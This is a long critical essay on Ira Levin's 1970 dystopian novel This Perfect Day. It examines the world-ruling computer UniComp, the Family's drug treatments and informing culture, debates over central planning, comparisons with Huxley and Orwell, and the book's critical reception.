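# UniComp and the Family in Ira Levin's This Perfect Day

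## What is This Perfect Day, and what kind of world does it describe?

*This Perfect Day* is a science fiction novel by the American writer Ira Levin, published by Random House in 1970. It is set in a future where a single computer beneath the Swiss Alps, UniComp, directs the lives of everyone on Earth, including where they live, what work they do, whom they marry and whether they have children. People call the computer Uni, the human race the Family, and one another members. The book is a dystopia, and critics tend to discuss it alongside Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949).

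Levin (1929–2007) was a New Yorker who began writing for television straight after university. The libertarian writer Jeff Riggenbach recounts his career in *Ira Levin and This Perfect Day*, the transcript of a 2010 podcast, published in Mises Daily. Levin's first novel, the crime story *A Kiss Before Dying*, was published in 1953, when he was 24, and won an Edgar award. His second, *Rosemary's Baby* (1967), in which a young woman in Manhattan bears Satan's child, made him famous. *This Perfect Day* came next, followed by *The Stepford Wives*. Hollywood filmed *Rosemary's Baby* and *The Stepford Wives* but not *This Perfect Day*, which Riggenbach thinks may be the least known of Levin's seven novels.

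Li RM35M4419, whose grandfather calls him Chip, grows up with doubts that his monthly drug treatments never quite remove. He joins a secret group whose members have learned to get their doses reduced. The authorities catch the group, but some years later Chip comes out of his drugged state again, abducts Lilac, a woman from the group, and escapes with her to an island of runaways. He comes to see the island as a prison that Uni keeps for troublemakers, and leads a small party back to the mainland to blow the computer up. Under the mountain, he learns that people called the programmers have secretly governed all along. They are led by a founder of the world state whom everyone else believes dead, and they recruit any saboteur good enough to reach them. Chip pretends to join, then kills the founder and destroys UniComp.

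### The history every member learns

The Family counts its years from the Unification, the founding of the world state, and calls anything older "pre-U". The story opens in year 141. Short accounts of the book disagree about when the computers of the five continents were merged. According to the review blog Mal Warwick on Books, this happened in the Unification itself, a century and a half before the story. The historian Ralph Raico, in Mises Wire's *This Perfect Hell*, puts the world government first and the merging of the computers later. Raico's order fits the novel better. Chip's grandfather, Papa Jan, worked on the construction of UniComp, and ordinary members die at about 62, so UniComp must be a good deal younger than the state it runs.

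UniComp is the greatest tourist attraction in the world, but tourists see only a row of pastel dummies. Papa Jan takes Chip to see the real computer.

Children learn the official history from a ball-bouncing rhyme: "Christ, Marx, Wood and Wei, / Led us to this perfect day." Every boy in the Family gets the name of one of these four founders (Jesus, Karl, Bob or Li), and their portraits hang everywhere. Levin never directly explains what each founder taught, so readers must infer it largely from the portraits.

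Christ is shown driving the money changers out of the temple, which presents him mainly as an enemy of greed. Marx is shown writing, and he supplies the theory of a society without private wealth. Bob Wood is the least developed of the four. One painting shows him presenting the Unification Treaty, so he was presumably the statesman who got the nations to merge. Wei Li Chun's picture has the most revealing title, *Wei Addressing the Chemotherapists*, because he is the founder who brought drugs into government. Another line of the rhyme says "All but Wei were sacrificed", and the children who recite it don't know that Wei is still alive.

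The society's emblem is a cross joined to a sickle, and its members celebrate both Christmas and Marxmas. When Raico first reviewed the book, in *Levin, "This Perfect Day"* (1975), he considered this merger of Christian and Marxist creeds one of its shrewdest guesses about where the world was going.

In the official history, humanity is also moving toward perfection, which is to start on Earth and then spread to the stars. Eijmael (2022), in the Leiden master's thesis *Big Brother, UniComp and the Circle*, quotes the slogan "One goal, one goal only, for all of us – perfection" (page 309 of the 2014 Corsair edition).

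### What the Family has achieved

People in the novel get a lot out of the arrangement. War, hunger and crime are gone, and medicine has beaten most diseases. tzerisle's *This Perfect Day by Ira Levin* (2012), another blog review, notes that guns and prisons survive only as museum exhibits. Emigration and strict control of births help hold the population steady at eight billion. Mal Warwick lists colonies on Mars, Venus, the moons of Saturn and Jupiter and several planets of other stars, but the novelist Jo Walton, looking back at the book in Reactor, says the starships are still on their way.

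Even the weather is controlled, so rain falls only at night. Dampers are supposed to hold the plates of the Earth's crust in place, but an earthquake still occurs and advances the plot.

This society also has a rough equality that a reader in 1970 could not have taken for granted. Walton points out that men and women do the same jobs and share the care of children, with no double standard about sex. Everyone speaks one language. Geneticists have bred out most of the visible differences between people, so nearly everyone has tan skin, brown slanted eyes and much the same build. Chip has one green eye because the science is not yet perfect. The worst swear words are "fight" and "hate", and children learn that losing is the same as winning.

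People in the Family are content. The treatments contribute a great deal to this, but the contentment is real, and Walton contrasts it with the fear and backbiting of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. This makes Levin's world harder to argue against than Orwell's. Hardly anyone would choose Orwell's Oceania over a normal country, but the Family would do better than a normal country on nearly anything a statistical office can measure.

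Members do not choose their work or their partners, and they regard the wish to choose as a symptom of illness. Once he can think a little more clearly, Chip describes this as a trade. He says that people before the Unification "gave up efficiency – in exchange for freedom", and that the Family has done the reverse. Lilac replies that "we" did nothing of the kind: "It was done for us" (page 125). Both assume that the efficiency is real.

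### Ruling machines before UniComp

The idea of a computer in charge of the world was already familiar by 1970. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers* traces it to the pulp magazines, where artificial brains often went mad and attacked their makers, as in Edmond Hamilton's *The Metal Giants* (1926). John W. Campbell took a kinder view in "The Machine" (1935), in which a benevolent machine leaves humanity because people who can rely on it for everything will stagnate.

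Levin's book belongs to a later type, in which the machine rules more or less benignly and people rebel against it anyway. The Encyclopedia calls such revolts commonplace and gives two earlier examples, Francis G. Rayer's *Tomorrow Sometimes Comes* (1951) and Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960).

Isaac Asimov disagreed with the rebels. He had defended a society run by machines as early as his story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), and he never really changed his mind. In 1975, five years after Levin's novel, the *New York Times* commissioned a story from him on this theme. He wrote "The Life and Times of MULTIVAC", a satire about whether a revolt against such a machine would be necessary, or even desirable.

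That is a fair question to ask of stories like Rayer's or Dick's, but the ending of Levin's novel makes it less clear that the question applies there. The Encyclopedia separately groups novels in which a well-meaning political and technical elite uses computers to repress people, including D. G. Compton's *The Steel Crocodile*, also from 1970. *This Perfect Day* reads like a revolt against a machine for most of its length, but it fits this group once the programmers appear, so someone who agrees with Asimov about machines could still object to Wei.

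The novel also draws clearly on Huxley and Orwell. According to a page from Aberystwyth University, earlier anti-utopian novels were vague about the technology of universal surveillance, and Levin supplied a central computer. The page also traces the use of drugs to manage behaviour to *Brave New World*. Uni is enormous and housed in a mountain, which reflects the period when the novel was written. Eijmael notes that computers had existed for about thirty years by then, but desktop computers had not yet arrived and science fiction writers mostly failed to foresee the microprocessor.

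### Levin and Ayn Rand

Libertarians have claimed the novel as one of their own, partly because of Levin's apparent interest in Ayn Rand. Rand, a novelist and philosopher who called her system Objectivism, argued for individualism and free markets in *The Fountainhead* (1943) and *Atlas Shrugged* (1957). Riggenbach writes in Mises Daily that Levin "seems to have" read and liked both books and attended lectures at the Nathaniel Branden Institute, which taught Rand's ideas in New York.

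Accounts differ somewhat on whether Levin belonged to Rand's circle. Barbara Branden's 1986 biography of Rand lists him among the accomplished adults who began to join Rand's circle of friends in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Nathaniel Branden, who had run the institute, told Riggenbach by email that Levin "was never a member of the Objectivist circle", but added that Levin had come to his home once or twice for the evening when Rand was there. Erika Holzer, who belonged to the inner circle in the mid-1960s, suggested only that the two might have met after a lecture or that Levin might have visited Rand's apartment once.

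These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Branden was denying that Levin was a member, and Levin could have spent an evening or two in the same room without being one. It seems safe to say that Levin had met Rand and knew what she taught.

How much Rand influenced the novel is harder to settle. Riggenbach finds her influence obvious, and the novel's hostility to selflessness as a state creed does resemble her views. But a writer on the left could have imagined the same world. Eijmael compares it with *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), in which the Marxist philosopher Herbert Marcuse described a "comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom" in modern industrial countries. Except for "democratic", the description fits the Family. A careful follower of Rand would also not have written the scene in which Chip, reading forbidden history books, is amazed at how many unproductive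 people the old world supported, including soldiers, tax-gatherers, bankers and share-traders. Riggenbach readily accepts that soldiers belong on the list but objects to the bankers, and concludes that Levin never studied the economics Rand recommended.

The closest thing to a comment from Levin on the matter that has surfaced is a joke. Raptis Rare Books' *This Perfect Day* describes a first edition that he inscribed to two close friends, Evy and Mort Barrow, telling Evy that "if you were a computer you could pick out the right girl for me". In another private joke, the Swedish book that Chip struggles to translate in the novel is *A Kiss Before Dying*, according to *This Perfect Day (Book)*, a page on Levin's official website.

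### What reviewers made of it

The inscription is also useful for its date, 19 February 1970. The web page of Kirkus Reviews, the American trade journal, dates both the book and its own review to February 1969, which cannot be right. Author Wars' *This Perfect Day*, a bibliographic record of the first printing, notes that the jacket is marked "2/70" and that Levin added a line at the back saying he finished the book in June 1969, four months after the supposed review. Most likely, the year on the Kirkus page is a typo and the novel came out in the middle of February 1970.

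Kirkus's reviewer called the book "disappointingly lifeless", complained that it never gets beyond its opening premises, and suspected that it would sell on the author's name alone. The review ended with the pun "Uni-vacuous". Joanna Russ was ruder in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* of February 1971, where she pretended to have mistaken the title for *Son of Brave New World*. She found the book "smooth as Crisco", a well-made example of a bad kind of fiction in which every conclusion is settled in advance. *Look* magazine's reviewer liked it more, and Little, Brown, the British publisher, still quotes the review's description of the book as a cross between *Brave New World* and *Doctor Who*.

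The novel's acclaim seems to have come later and from libertarians, so there is some reason to doubt the claim in *The rise of the Therapeutic State* (Grossberg, 2020) that it was widely acclaimed on publication as one of the best dystopias ever written. Raico's 1975 review describes an "underground libertarian sensation" that spread by word of mouth, and ranks the book above both Huxley and Orwell. In 1992 the Libertarian Futurist Society, a group of science fiction readers, gave it the Prometheus Hall of Fame Award for classic fiction. Grossberg, writing for the society, explains the novel's appeal by drawing on the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who feared a "therapeutic state" that would medicate its citizens by force for their own good.

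Critics without that stake in the book have mostly given it mixed reviews. In a 1986 reference work, the writer Cherry Wilder thought the supposed utopia's ideology was weak but the writing and invention were strong. In his 1990 guide to the genre, David Pringle gave the novel two stars out of four and described it as an update of Huxley, "lacking in originality but very professionally put together".

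Walton first read the novel at seven or eight and finds it as hard to put down as ever, though she finds the computer "laughable". She can't recommend the book wholeheartedly because of a scene in which Chip rapes Lilac, who afterwards comes to love him. Walton had reread the book often as a teenager but had completely forgotten the scene.

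## How does UniComp direct a member's life from birth to death?

UniComp governs mostly by answering small requests. Every member wears an unbreakable metal chain bracelet that carries their nameber. There are scanners in most doorways and wherever people collect food, materials or services. To go through a door, a member touches the bracelet to the scanner, which sends the nameber to UniComp, and UniComp grants or refuses permission. Members request meals, journeys and goods in the same way.

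Karl, Chip's roommate at one of his postings, secretly likes to draw, but UniComp won't approve the notebooks he wants. Chip gets them for him, which Mal Warwick on Books counts as Chip's first act of rebellion. Chip can do this because UniComp checks who takes an item but can't detect who uses it afterwards.

UniComp records each scanner touch. The records show which scanner a member touched last, and so roughly where he is, as well as what he has eaten and taken from the stores. UniComp gets much less information about what he says or does between scanners, so Karl can draw in private, the dissidents can hold meetings, and Chip can stand on an empty beach, shout "Fight it!" at the sky and wrench at his bracelet (page 167).

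Advisers fill part of this gap. At the weekly meeting, an adviser can call up a member's record on a telecomp and compare it with what the member confesses. When Chip starts having doubts as a small boy, his adviser checks on him and announces an extra treatment for the next day's lunch hour, and Chip's mother says, "Oh, what a relief" (page 9).

The scanners also rely on people's willingness to obey them. Papa Jan gets the ten-year-old Chip past them to see the real UniComp, apparently with nothing but an argument. He tells the boy that the computer belongs to the whole Family, so "it's partly your computer" (page 20). Most members would never try this, because they think of the bracelet as part of themselves. When the dissidents blindfold Chip and cover the nameber on his bracelet, he feels that he might drift off into space, "dissolve there and become nothing" (page 61).

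### The life of Li RM35M4419

UniComp makes its first decision about Chip before he exists, since his parents need its permission to conceive him, as Raico points out in Mises Wire. A couple can't conceive without permission because the monthly treatments include a contraceptive. UniComp presumably leaves the contraceptive out of the dose when it gives permission.

Girls are then named Anna, Mary, Peace or Yin, and boys are named after the four founders, so about a billion members share each name. Papa Jan can remember when there were many more names. A nine-character code distinguishes members who share a name. The 35 in Chip's code, RM35M4419, looks like his year of birth, since he seems to be about ten in year 145. If so, the other three letters and four digits allow roughly 176 million codes a year. A steady population of eight billion, dying at 62, needs about 129 million births a year,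 so Levin's format provides enough codes, though not by a huge margin.

UniComp also decides what work Chip will do. Papa Jan teaches him a game of "wanting things", in which he imagines the job he would pick for himself. An adviser tells him that picking is selfish, and "the whole idea of wanting one particular classification" soon seems silly to him (page 29). After technical training, UniComp classifies him as a genetic taxonomist, fourth class. When he later asks a girlfriend which classification she would pick, she finds the question sick and tells him, "We get classified; there's nothing to think about."

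The classification also determines where a member lives, because UniComp sends him to one posting after another around the world. Cities have codes instead of names, such as EUR00001, which Chip's family visits to see UniComp. A transfer changes little in daily life. The rooms are all alike, and the pictures on the walls come from the same small set.

UniComp decides whether a member marries, whom, and how many children the couple may have. According to tzerisle, it also chooses the children's names and schedules sex for ten minutes on Saturday nights. Members can have partners before marriage, as Chip does, but the dissidents regard choosing their own partners as part of their rebellion, so free choice can't be normal even before marriage. Chip eventually marries Lilac and has a son with her on the island of runaways, where they don't need permission.

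### Death at about 62

Members believe that 62 years is simply how long people live. The Family teaches them that lives before the Unification were far shorter, so they see 62 as a triumph of medicine.

In fact UniComp has them killed. Riggenbach, in Mises Daily, describes a poison in the monthly treatment, while TV Tropes, a wiki that catalogues plot devices, describes an overdose of the treatment itself. "Overdose" is more exact, because almost anything in a treatment is poisonous in a large enough amount. The visit need not look unusual, since the member touches his bracelet to a scanner, as he has done every month of his life, and receives the dose UniComp has set.

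Some members die at 61 and others at 63. Chip, who works out the truth while his treatments are reduced, thinks UniComp varies the date by a few months on purpose, "so that everything isn't too suspiciously tidy" (page 118). He believes UniComp went through all its data and chose 62 because it was the most efficient age for people to die, better than 61 or 63 and better than "bothering with artificial hearts". Younger members have already trained for the jobs that fall vacant. Riggenbach likewise writes that shortly after 62, the average member starts to cost the Family more than he contributes.

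Chip is inferring this, but his account makes more sense than the alternative, that the Family kills people to keep its numbers down. UniComp controls births, so it could hold the population at eight billion with any lifespan. If members lived to 82, it would approve about 98 million births a year instead of 129 million. But there would be many more old people, who need more care and do less work.

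Members are so alike genetically that their bodies never reject a transplanted organ, so surgeons could presumably keep many of them alive for decades past the age limit.

### One body, one cake

Chip's job is to help make people more alike. Once he can think clearly about it, he sees that his work will only "solidify the universal sameness". Breeding produces much of this sameness, and the treatments produce some of the rest by keeping men from growing beards and women from developing large breasts. One character describes the result as "like peas in a pod".

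People with visible differences tend to feel guilty about them. The dissidents are an odd-looking group by the Family's standards, probably not by coincidence. Chip has a green eye, Lilac has unusually dark skin, King is too tall, and a woman called Snowflake is an albino.

The geneticists have also started to work on temperament. Raico describes scientists trying to remove the biological basis of aggression and egotism and replace it with docility. Wei later tells Chip that he looks forward to a Family "improved genetically so that treatments no longer are needed" (page 309). Heredity would then do much of what UniComp now does with monthly drugs.

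Members' goods are as uniform as their bodies. Everyone wears the same coveralls and lives among the same windowless concrete slabs, all built since the Unification. Everyone eats totalcakes, which supply all the nutrition they need, and drinks tea or coke. According to Mal Warwick, this is because growing and cooking many kinds of food would be inefficient. About halfway through Chip's life, the Family introduces a second flavour of totalcake.

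### Could the Family's economy work?

Riggenbach doesn't believe central planning could produce even the Family's modest prosperity, let alone sustain it for more than a hundred years. His argument goes back to the economist Ludwig von Mises. Suppose a planner can build a bridge out of steel or concrete and wants to know which is less wasteful. In a market economy, the prices of steel and concrete help, because they reflect what other people would pay to use the same materials for something else. Without markets, the planner has no such prices. Riggenbach adds that the Family can't copy prices from abroad, because no free economy of any size is left.

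Levin's world makes the planner's job easier than it has ever been for a real government. UniComp doesn't have to work out how many people would rather have jam than cheese, and drugs and schooling keep members from wanting much that it hasn't planned for. But this only makes it easier to decide which finished goods to produce. A totalcake still needs fields, fertiliser, factories and transport, each of which can be arranged in many ways. The Family also builds starships and controls the weather, and giving members the same goods doesn't make either task simpler.

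In "The Computer and the Market", published in 1967, three years before the novel, the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that a computer could calculate prices for a socialist economy. Earlier economists had shown that a system of simultaneous equations could describe such an economy in balance, and that its solution would give planners the prices they needed. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of equations in practice. In the 1930s Lange proposed finding the prices by trial and error, raising the price of a good whenever demand exceeded supply and lowering it whenever supply exceeded demand. By the 1960s he thought this was unnecessary because, with the equations on a computer, "we shall obtain the solution in less than a second".

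Lange thought of the market as an old, slow computer. He thought electronic computers could do something for long-term planning that markets never could. The planners choose a goal, such as the largest possible rise in national income over some period, and list the limits on their resources. The computer then calculates "shadow prices". The shadow price of steel, for instance, is how much more of the goal the plan could achieve with one extra tonne of it. UniComp could use such figures to choose between steel and concrete without copying anyone's prices, so Lange answers much of Riggenbach's objection.

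He was defending a much less total system than the Family's, though. He accepted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer. He also left consumer goods to the market, where real purchases would show whether the computer's forecasts were right. The Family has given up that check, since a member who is tired of totalcakes can't buy anything else.

Hayek also argued that much of the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among people on the spot and never reaches a planner. Faster computers don't solve this. A scanner can count cakes, but it won't detect that someone in the bakery knows a better way to mix the dough, and a heavily treated baker may be less likely to think of one.

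Economists still argue about this. Even after the collapse of the Soviet Union, Cockshott and Cottrell (1996), building on Lange, argue in *Information and Economics* that modern information technology makes a fair and efficient planned economy possible. Riggenbach is probably too confident that the Family's economy couldn't last. A computer with good production data could plausibly keep feeding and clothing people who want very little, but it is harder to believe that the same economy would have developed weather control.

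### Could one computer run everything?

In Reactor, Walton complains that UniComp is a single supercooled mainframe that controls the whole world every second, with no hard drive and no backups. Disabling the cooling plant wipes its memory, which is what Chip sets out to do.

Large computer systems today can answer 4.6 million requests a second, which is about what UniComp would receive if each of the eight billion members touched a scanner fifty times a day. The missing backup is much harder to excuse, because the Family's colonies on other planets have computers of their own, so its engineers know how to build more than one. Levin seems to have designed UniComp this way because he needed a machine that a man with explosives could destroy.

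Levin's bracelets and scanners were a better prediction. In 2012 the computer scientist Jeremy Pitt edited *This Pervasive Day*, a book on pervasive computing (filling people's surroundings with connected sensors, cameras and other devices) that used *This Perfect Day* as its unifying theme. In it, Farrer, Baurley and colleagues ask the reader to imagine clothes that measure blood pressure, heart rate and temperature and send the readings to distant computers. Software detects a problem and alerts a doctor, which helps the patient. But the information then passes to an actuary, then to an insurer, and then to an employer.

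A member of the Family would be used to a device on the body identifying someone, a distant computer checking the record, and treatment following for the person's own good. Sharing data with insurers and private employers would be unfamiliar, because the Family has neither and a member's data goes to one authority. Levin also overestimated the effort tracking would take. His members have to touch a scanner each time, whereas the clothes report continuously without the wearer doing anything.

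Pitt's book is a good reply to anyone who thinks Levin's technology is simply out of date, but not to Walton's point about the mainframe. Pervasive computing runs on many machines in many places, so a saboteur who blew up one would achieve very little. Walton thinks networked computers have so far brought more freedom and creativity than Levin expected, but they could be tools of oppression, and it wasn't foolish of Levin to think so.

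## What keeps the members content and obedient?

Members could cheat the scanners fairly easily, but hardly any want to, mainly because of the treatment they receive each month. A member touches a scanner, puts an arm through a rubber-rimmed opening in a machine, and feels a warm, smooth disc settle against the skin. A 2019 review on the blog Venusian Frog Broth quotes Levin's description of how the disc then "tickled-buzzed-stung" Chip's arm.

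### What the treatments do

When Chip first meets the dissidents, they ask him what he thinks is in a treatment. He lists vaccines, enzymes, the contraceptive and "sometimes a tranquilizer". King, one of the dissidents, corrects him: "Always a tranquilizer". King adds that treatments also contain LPK, which reduces aggressiveness but also "joy and perception and every other fighting thing the brain is capable of" (page 63). When Chip protests that the treatments help people, King replies that they do more harm than good and "make us into machines".

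King runs a Medicenter, where members get their treatments, so he should know their effects. He may exaggerate because he is trying to win a recruit, but Chip's later experience mostly supports his account. Chip has had only five or six dreams in his life before his dose falls, and the dreams he has afterward are far more vivid. When he comes out of his drugged state again years later, memories return "in sharper, more anguishing detail" (page 166), so the drugs had apparently dulled his memory as well as his moods. He also finds that he hates Uni and badly wants Lilac.

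The treatments weaken sexual desire without removing it. Raico, in Mises Wire, describes a medication that lowers aggression and limits the sex drive to a "lackadaisical once-a-week encounter" on Saturday nights. A little sex may even help keep order. According to tzerisle, UniComp assigns Chip a partner when he is 14, and for a while he finds it hard to think about anything else. The dissidents, on lower doses, have sex more often and enjoy it more.

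Venusian Frog Broth quotes a line that shows how a treated member takes bad news. Chip thinks of marrying, but once he learns that he won't be allowed children, "there didn't seem much point". An untreated man might be heartbroken or furious, but Chip drops the idea without hiding any misery and without anyone having to threaten him.

### How the Family corrects a doubt

A standard dose wouldn't work on everyone, and a dose that works this year may not work next year. UniComp therefore needs reports of members who have started to have odd thoughts. Usually someone close to the member notices and tells an adviser, or the member confesses to the adviser himself. The adviser consults UniComp, which changes the dose.

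As a small boy, Chip learns about incurables, members who "get sick" and leave the Family (page 5), and begins to wonder whether the treatments always work. This doubt earns him the extra treatment, which will be "probably a bit of tranquilizer" (page 9). The "probably" suggests that even advisers don't know exactly what UniComp puts in a dose. They also seem to think tranquillisers are for special occasions, as the adult Chip does until King corrects him. Nobody in the scene seems to be deceiving the boy on purpose. His mother is relieved, and Chip is eager for the treatment because the thoughts upset him.

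Years later Chip himself reports somebody, his roommate Karl. Karl's notebook drawings show members without bracelets, which makes them worse than a forbidden hobby, because incurables take off their bracelets. Chip keeps quiet for some time and then tells his adviser. He feels uneasy afterwards but talks himself out of it: "How could it be wrong to help a sick brother?" (page 51). He decides that his real mistake was staying silent while Karl got sicker.

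Eijmael compares this with *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the Party trains children as Spies. In both books, ordinary people do much of the work of a secret police. But in Orwell's novel a little girl denounces her father and he ends up in the cells of the Ministry of Love, whereas Chip expects Karl to feel better soon and, by the Family's standards, is probably right. Chip reported Karl out of loyalty, so appealing to that loyalty wouldn't have saved him.

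The habit of informing survives a lower dose, at least for a while. When Chip gets to know the dissidents, he wonders whether he ought to report them too. To him, keeping quiet would mean abandoning them, as if he weren't his brother's keeper. But he has also begun to suspect that "helping" them is wrong, and asks "how could both be wrong?" (page 77). In the Bible, Cain asks whether he is his brother's keeper to avoid answering for a murder, but the Family has turned the phrase into a duty to inform. Raico's 1975 review describes an ideology of "love" that crushes individuality, and Chip's treatment of Karl is a good example.

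### What members say and celebrate

When one member thanks another, the polite reply is "No, thank Uni". Eijmael explains that members learn from this that the computer provides everything. The custom must also make it harder for them to feel that they owe one another anything, or that they have done anything themselves.

The Family isn't embarrassed by sex or nudity, so its swear words come from violence. Raico's example of a truly shocking remark is "Fight you, brother-hater!" This is partly a joke, but it also means that anyone who decides to resist Uni has to describe the plan with one of the dirtiest words in the language. The Family keeps the word "fight" but makes people ashamed to say it, whereas Orwell's Party cuts dangerous words out of Newspeak, its official language, so that people will eventually have no way to express the ideas.

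"Losing's the same as winning" sounds kinder. A longer version on Goodreads' *This Perfect Day Quotes* begins "Did you lose the game?", so the speaker presumably wants to comfort someone. The saying also teaches children that there is no point in trying to do better than anyone else.

The ball-bouncing rhyme lists the four founders four times, moving the first name to the end each time. It credits them with "lovely schools and parks" and ends with "Made us humble, made us good". Children who sing it learn that their goodness was a gift from the founders. Mal Warwick on Books quotes a companion song for adults, which praises "One mighty Family" free of selfishness, aggressiveness and greed, with "Each member giving all he has to give" and getting what he needs to live. This is Marx's slogan about abilities and needs, except that UniComp decides what each member can give and what he needs.

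Members sing anthems at Christmas and Marxmas. Wednesday is now Woodsday, March is the month of Marx, and people use the founders' names to express surprise or worry. As he grows up, Chip finds the sameness of the founders' pictures vaguely disturbing, until his next treatment removes the feeling. Wei doesn't expect his own circle to put up with this, and tells Chip that untreated people "can't and shouldn't live their lives on cakes and TV and *Marx Writing*" (page 306).

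At the weekly confession, members tell their advisers about their own faults and other people's. Unlike a Catholic priest, who has to keep a confession secret, an adviser passes it on to UniComp, and the member may get a stronger dose of drugs instead of a penance. After years of this, members learn to report a doubt before they have thought much about it.

It is hard to say whether the drugs or the lessons do more to keep members content and obedient. Wei mostly credits the drugs, saying that the Family without treatments would be "mean and foolish and aggressive" (page 306). But the dissidents' leader takes reduced doses and knows what full doses do, and he still won't rebel. As Riggenbach recounts in Mises Daily, he tells Chip that the most they can hope for is "a pipe and a few jokes" and some extra sex. He no longer believes in the Family but can't imagine it ending, so he poses little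 threat to UniComp.

### Why nobody can disagree

The Family calls Karl, the dissidents and anyone who wants to pick a job "sick". It does have an argument against letting people pick. As tzerisle puts it, everyone suffers if there are too many artists and not enough plumbers. In another society, somebody could answer that plumbers should get longer holidays, or that a plumber could draw in the evenings. But if Karl says he would rather draw, members ask what is wrong with him instead of whether he has a point, and they treat anything he says in his own defence as further evidence that he is ill.

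Raico sums up the Family's philosophy as "no ethical or political conflicts, only medical problems". Members apply this to themselves. When the dissidents suggest that Chip trick Uni, he wonders how sick he must be even to consider it.

The treatments also make the diagnosis seem right, because Chip's doubts go away after a dose, much as a fever might. But a drug can remove a belief without showing that the belief was false, just as LPK reduces joy without showing that joy is a delusion.

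The Family "helps" dissidents with drugs instead of punishing them, as a 2012 review on the blog Elsewhen Library notes. This can be read more generously as a sign that the Family has become kinder, and it is surely better than shooting them. But C. S. Lewis saw a danger in this sort of mercy in his essay "The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment" (1949). He argued that a convict goes home after serving a sentence that is supposed to fit the crime, while a patient has to stay until the experts say he is cured. In the Family, even the cured receive treatments every month until they die.

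### The dispute over consent

The dissidents try to get Chip to think about his treatments in nonmedical terms. Zenwind (2015), in *Book Review*, points out that "consent" is a new idea to him. The dissidents explain it as "your body is yours, not Uni's", meaning he is free to refuse them.

Chip is scornful at first. He thinks consent has nothing to do with a treatment that keeps him healthy. He also thinks a refusal would hurt other people, because his health is "an integral part of the health and well-being of the entire Family". Uni has given him food, clothes and an education, and even permitted his conception, so he thinks it would be ungrateful to trick it.

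The point about other people's health is a serious argument for vaccines, because someone who refuses one may infect others. Real governments have made vaccination compulsory for that reason. Chip could extend the argument to aggression, since violent people hurt others too. Extending it to joy or perception is much harder, because his vivid dreams don't harm his neighbours. But UniComp gives the vaccines and LPK together, so a member can't accept the vaccines and refuse the LPK.

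The argument from gratitude is weaker. Chip owes Uni his food and clothes only because the Family has left him no other way to get them.

King has a different objection, that the treatments do more harm than good. A drug that reduced aggression without reducing joy might satisfy him, but not someone who thinks that Chip's body is his own, because UniComp would still be treating Chip without his consent.

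Asking members what they want wouldn't settle the matter either. Treated members would say they want their treatments, but the treatments affect their judgement. Untreated members might say no, and the Family would call them sick. The best person to ask is probably someone who has lived both ways. Chip has, and he doesn't want to go back. tzerisle suspects many people would want to, since freedom brings anxiety and stress and there are advantages to being "comfortably numb".

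Chip doesn't always respect consent himself. He abducts Lilac and takes her off her treatments against her will, relying on her to agree once she can think clearly. She does later agree, but the Family could defend what it did to Karl in the same way.

### Orwell's fear and Huxley's pleasure

One paperback cover of the novel shows a woman with a shaven head and a heavy black glove marked "Uni". Venusian Frog Broth calls this the wrong image because Levin's tyranny is "insidious and soft". The German title, which means "The Gentle Monsters", fits the novel much better.

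In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, O'Brien tortures the hero, Winston, and tells him that "Obedience is not enough". He thinks only suffering can prove that Winston is obeying the Party's will and not his own. UniComp doesn't need this proof, because a contented member does the same work without it. Orwell had already shown a regime that calls dissent an illness, since O'Brien also tells Winston that he has brought him in to cure him. But Winston dreads his cure, whereas Chip as a boy looks forward to his.

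*Brave New World* is the more obvious comparison. The *New York Times Book Review*, as quoted by Hachette Australia, called *This Perfect Day* "Ira Levin's Brave New World", and Pringle thought it an unoriginal update of Huxley. These judgments are largely fair, because Huxley had already written about a world state that controls births, keeps people calm with a drug called soma, and has islands for misfits.

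Levin's drugs serve a different purpose from Huxley's, however. Huxley's state controls its citizens by giving them extra pleasure, including plenty of sex and entertainment, and soma when they want a holiday from their worries. Members of the Family get totalcakes and sex once a week, which is less pleasure than they would otherwise have, and the treatments keep them from minding. They also don't choose when to take the drug or how much. The weekly interview, the personal dose and the friend who informs out of kindness owe much more to medicine than to Huxley. Elsewhen Library doesn't find the novel very original either, but makes an exception for its use of drugs as a cure for all social problems, which seems fairer than Pringle's verdict.

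In 1975 Raico wrote that Levin's future was the one "we have to fear", unlike Orwell's "Stalinist-infected nightmare" or Huxley's mixture of state control and consumer pleasure. But Levin's world depends on a drug nobody has, which makes everybody docile yet still able to do genetics and build starships. Levin seems to have noticed this problem, since, as Walton points out, treated people in the novel don't make good programmers.

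Raico may also have been too quick to set Stalinism aside, since a government can use fear and medicine together. In 1970, the year the novel came out, the Soviet authorities put the biologist Zhores Medvedev, a critic of the regime, in a psychiatric hospital.

Raico also thought that Levin's view of mental health specialists could have come from Thomas Szasz, and Grossberg reads the whole novel in terms of Szasz's ideas. In *The Myth of Mental Illness* (1961), Szasz argued that psychiatrists treat people's "problems in living" as if they were diseases. He opposed forced psychiatric treatment throughout his career. The Family's use of the word "sick" fits his argument well. But Levin only shows a society that calls healthy people ill, which doesn't support Szasz's larger claim that mental illness is a myth.

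Walton objects that real drugs have given us "depressed people who can function for the first time in their lives". Nobody in the novel seems to benefit in this way. This is a gap in the book, but it doesn't much weaken Levin's case against the treatments. For someone with depression, a drug that works may bring back joy, which is roughly the opposite of what LPK does. Szasz objected to force, not to drugs as such, so he could have accepted that person's choice to take such a drug, a choice UniComp doesn't offer members.

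## How does Chip come to rebel, and who turns out to rule?

Chip's grandfather, Papa Jan, gives him his first push toward rebellion. He calls the boy Chip, as in "chip off the old block", because the boy has the same green eye as Papa Jan's grandfather, who flew on the first expedition to Mars. Raico notes in Mises Wire that Papa Jan often seems to mean the opposite of what he says, which confuses the boy.

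When Papa Jan gets the ten-year-old Chip in to see the real UniComp, he tells him that the computer "belongs to you, not the other way around" (page 20). He also tells him about a tunnel left from the construction work, and later teaches him the game of wanting things. Chip still grows up to be a mostly good member, and even reports Karl. But he remembers what Papa Jan told him, including about the tunnel, which he needs more than twenty-five years later.

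### The secret group

Chip's small oddities attract the attention of some members who are hiding oddities of their own. In a secret note, they tell him, "You are only partly alive" (page 56). The note disturbs him, partly because the writers know so much about his past. He is used to Uni keeping track of him, but he had no idea that anyone else was.

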